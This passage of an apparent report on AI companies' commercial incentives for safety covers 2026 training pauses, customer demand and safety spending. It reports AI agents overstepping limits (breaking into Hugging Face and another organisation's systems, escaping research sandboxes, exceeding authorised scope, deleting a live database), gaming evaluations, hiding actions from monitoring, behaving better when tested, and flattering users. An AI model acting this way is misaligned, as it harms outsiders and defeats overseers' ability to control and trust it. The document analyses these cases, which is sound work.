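Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company also reportedly says that model versions released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That figure presumably comes from the amended November prospectus, since the October version included accounts only through June.

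Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and 80% of that is about $13.6 billion, or $4.5 billion a month. Anthropic would have lost about that much for each month of delay if none of those versions had been available and the customers who used them had bought nothing instead.

The true loss would be well below that. Most customers would have kept paying for an older version, so the 80% reflects how quickly they switch to new models and is weak evidence of how much they would spend without them. A safety problem may also delay only one model, and some customers would buy later. Lost profit would be smaller than lost revenue, because Anthropic would avoid some of the cost of running the models.

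An estimate based on revenue growth is lower. The Tech Portal reports that revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, or about 13.7% a month. If all of that growth had depended on new models and every model had arrived a month late, third-quarter revenue would have been about $14.9 billion, a loss of $2 billion. Even this estimate is too high, because some of the growth must have come from new customers for existing models. Both estimates are upper limits on the immediate loss, and they leave out what Anthropic would lose in later years from any customers who moved to a rival and stayed there.

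Even a fraction of $2 billion is large compared with the developer's reward for caution in the earlier worked example. Eliminating the accident risk would have saved the developer $400 million in expected losses, so it would have rejected a delay that cost $500 million, even though that delay would have been worth $10 billion to everyone combined.

Nobody has measured how much revenue a developer loses by falling behind. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and then grew much more slowly. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to how Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. He says that users disliked several versions of its Opus model and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Astra reached its first customers only in September, so it can't explain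 much of the third-quarter slowdown. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for Anthropic's coding tool and other products may be close to saturation. If so, releasing models faster would not have helped much.

Slow growth is dangerous for Anthropic because it has committed to spend so much on compute. Understanding AI calculates that the company's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending.

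### Reports of shorter testing

Press reports from 2025 suggest that this pressure had already shortened safety testing. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, down from months. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had about six months. The newspaper's sources linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

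OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it was confident in its methods. Its testing may well have become more efficient, because an automated test can do in an hour what once took a person a week. But some problems take time to find however fast the tests run. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

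Critics faulted Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Google published the card about three weeks later. The company said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. The delay doesn't show that Google skipped any tests, but it meant that people were using the model before outsiders could read about the tests.

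These reports are stronger evidence that schedules got shorter than that safety declined. Nobody has shown that a particular accident happened because a developer cut its testing short. The accidents that did change release schedules happened in 2026, during testing.

### What OpenAI gave up in August 2026

The Hugging Face attack happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. METR, which evaluates AI models, later reported that around 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on a board they had made, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

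OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training after learning on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some training later resumed under tighter security. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it wanted to "take the time necessary" to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. Fortune (2026) described the pause as the first time the company had halted parts of its AI development over safety.

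A written rule then further slowed the development of one model, OpenAI's Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's frontier safety policy, its published rules on what it must do when a model reaches a given level of danger. It required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so the rule had its own effect, though the attack must have made the rule harder to ignore.

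OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and held back some smaller experimental runs after that. It mostly lost time on its best models, since little of its computing power stood idle. Help Net Security reports that in the week after the August restrictions, OpenAI cut the number of GPUs (AI chips) used for Astra-class models by about 59% and raised the number used for other models by about 17%, which made up for most of the cut.

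OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement, though only a handful of partners got the most advanced cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026). Since it had not announced a release date beforehand, outsiders can't tell how late the model was.

The monitoring that OpenAI added may be the longer-lasting burden. OpenAI put its compute overhead at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A two-week pause ends, but this alignment tax lasts as long as the company keeps the monitoring. The company will also find it easier to cut the monitoring quietly than to cancel a pause.

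### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also had accidents during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner. An error left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings and opened someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had told everyone affected and had found no sign that the models tried to evade human oversight.

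Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause in training unreleased models lasted several weeks. Anthropic was responding to an incident, as OpenAI was when it paused for two weeks. Halting the evaluations also set back safety work, because Anthropic learned less about what its models could do during that time.

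According to the prospectus, Anthropic separately delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month. It wanted to better protect its intellectual property and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. This protection benefits the public, because theft of the weights could give criminals a dangerous model. But the weights are also Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company that cared only about profit might well have waited too.

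### September and the shelved release

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it suspended both training and internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found and used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems to escape and reach the live internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

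The pause led to some repairs, but outsiders can only partly check how complete they were. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

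OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra that it had planned to release to the public in October. Unlike a pause in training, this meant losing a product it could have started selling within weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Those results led to the decision, and no attack by the model on an outsider had been reported. Customers also had a stake in the results, since few businesses want an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

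All this is good evidence that competition doesn't always override safety concerns. The Hugging Face attack harmed an outsider, but OpenAI also had its own reputation to protect, because Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A simple account of externalities, based only on the harm to Hugging Face, would predict that OpenAI did little in response. A source told Axios that the incident had begun a broader change in how AI companies think about scaling up safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

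It is much weaker evidence that a developer would accept a long delay if its competitors did not. The training pauses lasted weeks, and both companies kept selling their existing models. They also paused in the same summer, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have if it had paused alone.

### Calls to slow down together

After the attack, several leading safety experts signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling on countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that companies and countries should start building tools for this coordination. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

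Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that slowing down to gain "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for alignment work (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Anthropic unilaterally promised to accept embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

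Letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than waiting a year. It could still make a later agreement easier, because rivals are more likely to trust a promise that someone else can check. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would slow down alone. He thinks its central business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and he reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's terms, a company with that expectation has very high exposure. The delay Amodei wants is at least ten times as long as the pauses either company took in 2026.

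## Whether customers pay for well-behaved AI systems

A developer can afford more safety work if customers will pay for the result. Customers will often pay to avoid faults that waste their own time or destroy their files. They have less reason to pay when the harm falls on someone else. They sometimes prefer the fault, and they can't reward an improvement they can't notice.

### How an alignment method became a product feature

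Christiano and colleagues, a group from OpenAI and DeepMind, published an early version of training on human feedback in 2017. They wanted a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write as a formula. In one demonstration, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly choosing the better of two short video clips.

Language models later had a similar problem. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word of a text. If a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might write a list of similar requests instead of an explanation. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, corrected this in three steps:

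1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the first model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

They called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training used less than 2% of the compute that had gone into GPT-3. The alignment tax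 was also small. InstructGPT did worse on some standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the new training.

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its paid service in January 2022 and used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year. Work that began as alignment research had made the product much easier to sell. But the method mostly aligned the model with what users wanted. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

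AI developers advertise improvements in how their models behave. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it said they were 65% less likely than the previous model to take shortcuts or exploit loopholes in tasks that invite them, such as by faking a test. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, made up answers 33% of the time in the company's own test of questions about people, about twice as often as the older o1. Four months after o3's release, OpenAI promoted GPT-5 partly on the claim that, when it reasoned before answering, its responses were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. The companies chose these tests, so the figures are better evidence of what they think buyers want than of how well the models behave.

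Customers can also punish a fault quickly when they know what happened, know which product caused it and have an audience. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing. The company's chief executive apologised publicly, promised a refund and announced that Replit would separate customers' test data from their live data.

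### What business buyers say and do

Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that enterprises want models that are easily controlled and understood, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic similarly tells investors in its prospectus that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises. It also suggests there that good behaviour towards consumers could lead to business sales. The prospectus, as quoted in The New Republic, calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home ask for it at work.

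Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but its sales are consistent with it. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 the year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A typical group of customers was spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, even counting those who had left.

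Buyers also pay extra for Claude when cheaper models are available. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models (which anyone can download) processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article also reports that open models trail closed ones by only about four months and that a Chinese rival to Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much. Customers may be paying for fewer mistakes, better code or a supplier their lawyers trust, but the spending figures don't show which.

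Surveys have the same weakness. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders for its mid-2025 market update. Only 11% had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Performance was the main reason for changing, but that could mean either that the model was more capable or that it followed instructions better.

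In a 2025 survey of software developers by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, two-thirds complained of AI answers that were almost right but not quite, and more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). Even so, 84% used AI tools or planned to. An AI company that fixed the problem would presumably win customers, but one that left it alone wouldn't lose many unless a rival did better.

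### What consumers will pay for

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) used an experiment to separate the effect of privacy on people's choices from the effects of other features. Each participant chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, or could take neither. The plans varied randomly and independently in monthly price, whether people at the company read users' conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers included sponsored content.

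The researchers analysed the choices with a conditional logit model. It gives each option j a value, V, and assumes that

chance of choosing j = exp(V_j) / sum of exp(V_k) over all the options k

A feature's dollar value is the amount it adds to V divided by the amount that one extra dollar of price subtracts. In an invented example, keeping conversations away from human reviewers adds 0.56 to V and each extra dollar a month subtracts 0.05, so the feature is worth $11.20 a month. If a plan with this feature costs $5 a month more than an otherwise identical plan, its V is 0.31 higher, and about 58% of the people who buy one of the two will choose the private plan.

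Participants valued the absence of human review at $11.20 a month, the absence of sponsored answers at $6.46, and keeping their data out of training at $2.97. They named price as the main reason for 38% of their choices. So consumers will pay for an AI company's good conduct if they are told which plan has it. However, no company sells an assistant with a known rate of concealed errors, and the experiment didn't measure what people would pay for one. The feature participants valued most, the absence of human review, also conflicts with some safety work, because a company may need to read conversations to find out whether someone is using its model to plan an attack.

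The plans were hypothetical, so nobody had to pay. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses real money. Participants talk to four assistants and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then pick one assistant at random, and anyone whose bid at least covers the cost of providing it gets the subscription at cost. Since the bid doesn't affect the price, participants have no reason to overstate or understate what they would pay. Researchers could use the same method to learn what people would pay for an assistant that invents fewer facts.

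### Share prices and sales after failures

In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot showed it making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. The market value of Google's parent, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion in a day. The error may have caused the fall, but Google had also given a disappointing presentation that day, just after Microsoft had unveiled its own AI search engine, and investors may have been worried about the competition.

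Broader evidence is thin. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk and tested whether stocks more exposed to each type had different average returns. The results varied by type. The paper focuses mostly on a category closely tied to news about AI governance and regulation. High values in this category tended to mean that policy was becoming clearer. Investors may therefore care about AI rules without punishing a company when its model misbehaves.

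*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared records of 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told US investors. The filings covered only half of the incidents that the researchers could match. Either the other incidents cost the companies too little to mention, or the companies failed to disclose a real risk to their profits. The paper leaves it to future work to test which is true by linking incidents to fines, lawsuits and share returns.

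Sales can grow despite embarrassing faults. Meta's Muse agent reached the top of Apple's App Store within days of its launch in September 2026. The New Republic describes a report that Muse, without telling a user, accepted a low offer for something he was selling on Facebook Marketplace and gave the buyer his home address. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in the quarter when it paused some training over its models' break-ins. Both companies' sales might have grown more slowly if such faults had been common.

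### Failures that buyers do not see

Buyers learn about a product by using it, which works badly for rare failures. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one model does something disastrous in one in 10 million sessions and a safer model does so in one in 100 million. A company that runs 100,000 sessions a year would have about a 1% chance of seeing a disaster in a year with the first model and a 0.1% chance with the second, so it would almost certainly see none with either.

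To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10 million sessions, a buyer would need to run about 30 million sessions without a failure, which would take 300 years at 100,000 sessions a year. A developer with perhaps a billion sessions a year across all its customers could expect 100 disasters from a model that fails once in 10 million sessions, and 10 from one that fails once in 100 million. The developer can therefore know far more than the buyer about how safe each model is, and a buyer who can't tell the two apart has no reason to pay more for the safer one.

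More sessions don't help if a model behaves well only when it seems to be under observation. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against covert action, such as hiding information or deliberately doing badly on a test. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which made it behave better and explains some of the improvement. Trained specialists can't tell how much of the improvement is real, so a purchasing department can't be expected to either.

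Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus still treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. That would be a natural way to write for investors, since customers complain about ordinary problems.

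Developers have a commercial reason to care about hidden failures because they use their own models. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. According to the prospectus, misaligned behaviour inside the company could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in future models. A hidden fault can therefore lose a developer money even if no customer finds it. This incentive grows as companies hand more work to their models, but it covers only harm to the company itself.

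Companies may also have reasons not to study harm from AI products already in use. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that the firms best placed to do so would risk sales and invite regulation by publishing what they found. Their argument is plausible, but university researchers neglected these harms almost as much. About 6% of their safety papers dealt with such high-stakes areas, compared with 4% of the companies' papers. The universities' lack of access to company data may partly explain this neglect.

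### Safety scores that rise with capability

If customers pay for capability, they also pay for any kind of safety that comes with it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which kinds of safety come with capability. They gave dozens of language models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score for each model. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

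Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, each had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. A developer could raise both scores just by building a more capable model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

Other tests gave different results. On WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more. The correlation between capability and the safety score was close to −0.9. Market demand for capability makes this problem worse unless developers address it separately.

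The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of subject. A well-calibrated model is, for example, right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, also improves with accuracy, and its correlation with capability was above 0.9. The correlation was only about 0.2 for a measure of calibration error alone.

The study undermines the use of safety benchmark scores as evidence of extra safety work when those scores correlate highly with capability. Such benchmarks still have value, since a patient who gets correct medical advice benefits whatever the cause. The correlation also doesn't prove that capability produced the safety, because the companies with the best models tend to spend the most on training them to behave.

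MASK, a 2025 benchmark by several of the same researchers, tests honesty separately from knowledge. The model first answers a neutral question, which establishes what it believes, and then faces pressure to say something else, for instance by being cast as a company's spokesperson. A false statement counts as a failure only if it differs from the model's earlier answer. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest. OpenAI's experience in 2026 also suggests that more capable models do not necessarily behave better. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its most capable released model, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

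### When users like the fault

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praising absurd business ideas and congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, after widespread mockery.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) how it had released a model that was too sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter or agree with users. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. It released the model because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like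 the new version.

Human feedback made GPT-3 follow instructions, but the same general method later made GPT-4o a worse model. People can usually tell whether a model has done what they asked, but find it much harder to tell whether it agrees with them because they are right.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. It also reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. A flattering model left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make peace, but they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If a company trains a model on such ratings, or on how often people return, the model will tend to flatter more, even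 if nobody decides that it should.

Customers object to flattery once it becomes ridiculous, as the speed of the April withdrawal shows, but they find milder flattery harder to give up. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

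Some of the protesters preferred GPT-4o's warmer style and others had built their routines around it, so they didn't necessarily miss being flattered. But OpenAI knew the model's faults and kept selling access to it because some customers wanted it. The company withdrew it only once few of those customers were left.

### Companion chatbots

Emotional attachment is much of what companies sell when they offer companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. A user who talks to one for hours every night may be both the company's best customer and the person the chatbot harms most.

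Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations that November. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

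The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide and that the company had put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company introduced parental controls the month after the family sued.

In both cases the company changed its product after families sued, and Character.AI gave up some of its users to do it. Neither change was a response to customers leaving. The early lawsuits did not make every competitor more cautious. Strauss and colleagues note that Meta later loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines also permitted "romantic" conversations with children. Meta said that those passages were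 a mistake and that it had removed them, but a senator opened an investigation.

### Refusals and monitoring

Customers complain when a model refuses a harmless request, and developers respond by trying to reduce such refusals. Anthropic said in March 2024 that its earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily, and it advertised Claude 3 as an improvement. Fewer unnecessary refusals benefit customers and need not harm anyone else, provided the model can distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones.

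Better safeguards can reduce the conflict. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. In its automated tests, 86% of attempts to trick Claude into giving such content succeeded without the classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by only 0.38 percentage points, but they raised the cost of running Claude by about 24%. Ordinary customers pay part of that added cost or occasionally have a request wrongly refused, and they get almost none of the benefit.

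People who say they care about safety don't clearly reward caution either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with the answers they preferred. Those who put more weight on safety were perhaps a little more favourable to refusals and disclaimers, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

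In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks. According to The New Republic, only Claude and one other chatbot consistently refused, and only Claude tried to dissuade the user. The companies behind the other eight were still in business, and few of their customers would ever encounter this fault.

Customers can push back against a safeguard that protects outsiders. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and answers from its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days so that it could detect new kinds of cyberattack. It conceded that the policy would "be unpopular with customers" and would put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't do the same. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers objected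 and that OpenAI offered eligible customers its most advanced models with no data retention. Mowshowitz linked this data-retention problem to Anthropic's slower third quarter.

In November Anthropic let business customers store the data on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). Anthropic's software still scans the stored data from time to time for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can read the conversation and decide what to do.

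Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, and it keeps much of the original protection. It should work well when a criminal has broken into an honest company's account. It is weaker if the customer is the attacker, because Anthropic would know that something looked wrong but couldn't see what.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic lost a very large customer, the Pentagon, over limits on how Claude could be used. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally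 designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred its products from the department's contracts.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the designation.

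The courts applied different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the district court read its statute as requiring a bad motive on the supplier's part and found none. The appeals court didn't dispute that finding, but it held that the law before it, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, required only a reasonable judgement that the product posed a risk. The government had shown that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The government argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this concern reasonable. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

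In an October filing, 17 former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They argued that Hegseth had announced the decision first and found reasons for it afterwards, and that companies would hesitate to adopt any safeguard the Pentagon might dislike. Anthropic has asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

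The commercial damage is hard to measure. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the case ends, and that customers may delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. The Pentagon has also told some of its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems, so one customer's objection can lead to the loss of several others. However, Anthropic's total revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. Some consumers took its side, and TechCrunch reported that Claude climbed to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days of the break. Anthropic could evidently afford to lose sales over this refusal while demand was growing so fast, but it might not be able to afford the next one, and a smaller company might not be able to either.

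### Who notices and who pays

| Type of failure | Who notices | Who pays | Does the market reward a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions, invented facts, faked tests, deleted files | The customer, often quickly | The customer, then the developer through lost sales | Usually |
| Needless refusals | The customer, at once | The customer, then the developer | Yes, and it may push developers to loosen useful safeguards as well |
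| Flattery | Often nobody, unless it is extreme | The user and the people around them | Only when it becomes obvious; users often prefer the milder kind |
| Unhealthy attachment to a companion chatbot | The family, often too late | The user and family, and the developer if they sue | Weakly; lawsuits have done more |
| Help with cyberattacks or violence | The victims, and the developer if it monitors use | Mostly the victims | Little, and monitoring can cost sales |
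| Surveillance or weapons uses that a developer considers unsafe | The people affected, if they find out | The people affected | Mixed: Anthropic's limits lost it the Pentagon and attracted some consumers |
| Concealed aims, or different behaviour under test | Possibly the developer, possibly nobody | The developer, its customers and outsiders | Hardly at all through sales, though developers also need to trust the models they use themselves |
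| Rare catastrophic acts | Everyone, after the event | Mostly outsiders | Hardly at all before the first disaster |

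## How much money, computing power and staff go to safety

No frontier developer appears to publish a yearly total for its safety spending, so outsiders have to estimate it from financial accounts, shares of compute, headcounts and lists of papers. Each measure depends heavily on what counts as safety, so the same company can appear to devote a lot to safety by one measure and little by another.

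### What the accounts leave out

US accounting rules require listed companies to report their total spending on research and development, but not to divide it by purpose. One Anthropic researcher might make Claude better at coding while another looks for signs of deception in it, and both salaries can be included in the same R&D total. Alphabet reported $49.3 billion of R&D for 2024 and Meta reported $43.9 billion, but neither gave a separate figure for AI safety.

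Anthropic gave no figure for safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides the accounts in the public version into three main costs: serving paying customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. Alignment research presumably falls under R&D, while the filters that check customers' requests may count as a cost of serving customers.

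Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.38 billion of that on serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow for those six months at $3.9 billion, so it had plenty of cash, and its safety researchers probably find it harder to get chips than money.

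Even when a company publishes its safety spending, the figure may include work unrelated to AI safety. In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that Meta had invested more than $20 billion in safety and security since 2016. That total included moderating posts on Facebook and Instagram, so readers can't use it to estimate how much Meta spent on aligning its AI models.

Grants are easier to trace, but they are a small and separate part of the effort. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research and $1 million to an AI safety fund, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, but most of its announced priorities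 lie outside alignment, such as curing diseases, helping workers and preparing for biological threats, including natural ones.

Outside graders don't measure how much AI developers spend on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, regularly publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an independent panel grades developers. In the 2025 editions, the panel graded six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing, but not spending. In the summer 2025 edition, no developer scored above a D for "existential safety", which covers preparation for controlling very powerful AI.

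### OpenAI's 20% promise

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it, citing sources who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for more chips and that the team's use had never come close to 20%. A source told TechCrunch that managers often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

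Most of these sources were anonymous, but Leike spoke publicly and his account agrees with theirs. OpenAI could fairly have answered that it had until 2027 to deliver, and that a new team rarely has enough experiments ready to use a fifth of a company's chips. But OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after the announcement, which made that defence much weaker.

Even staff could find such promises hard to check. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the company compartmentalized the details of its safety procedures. "I could never really tell what we had promised," the employee wrote.

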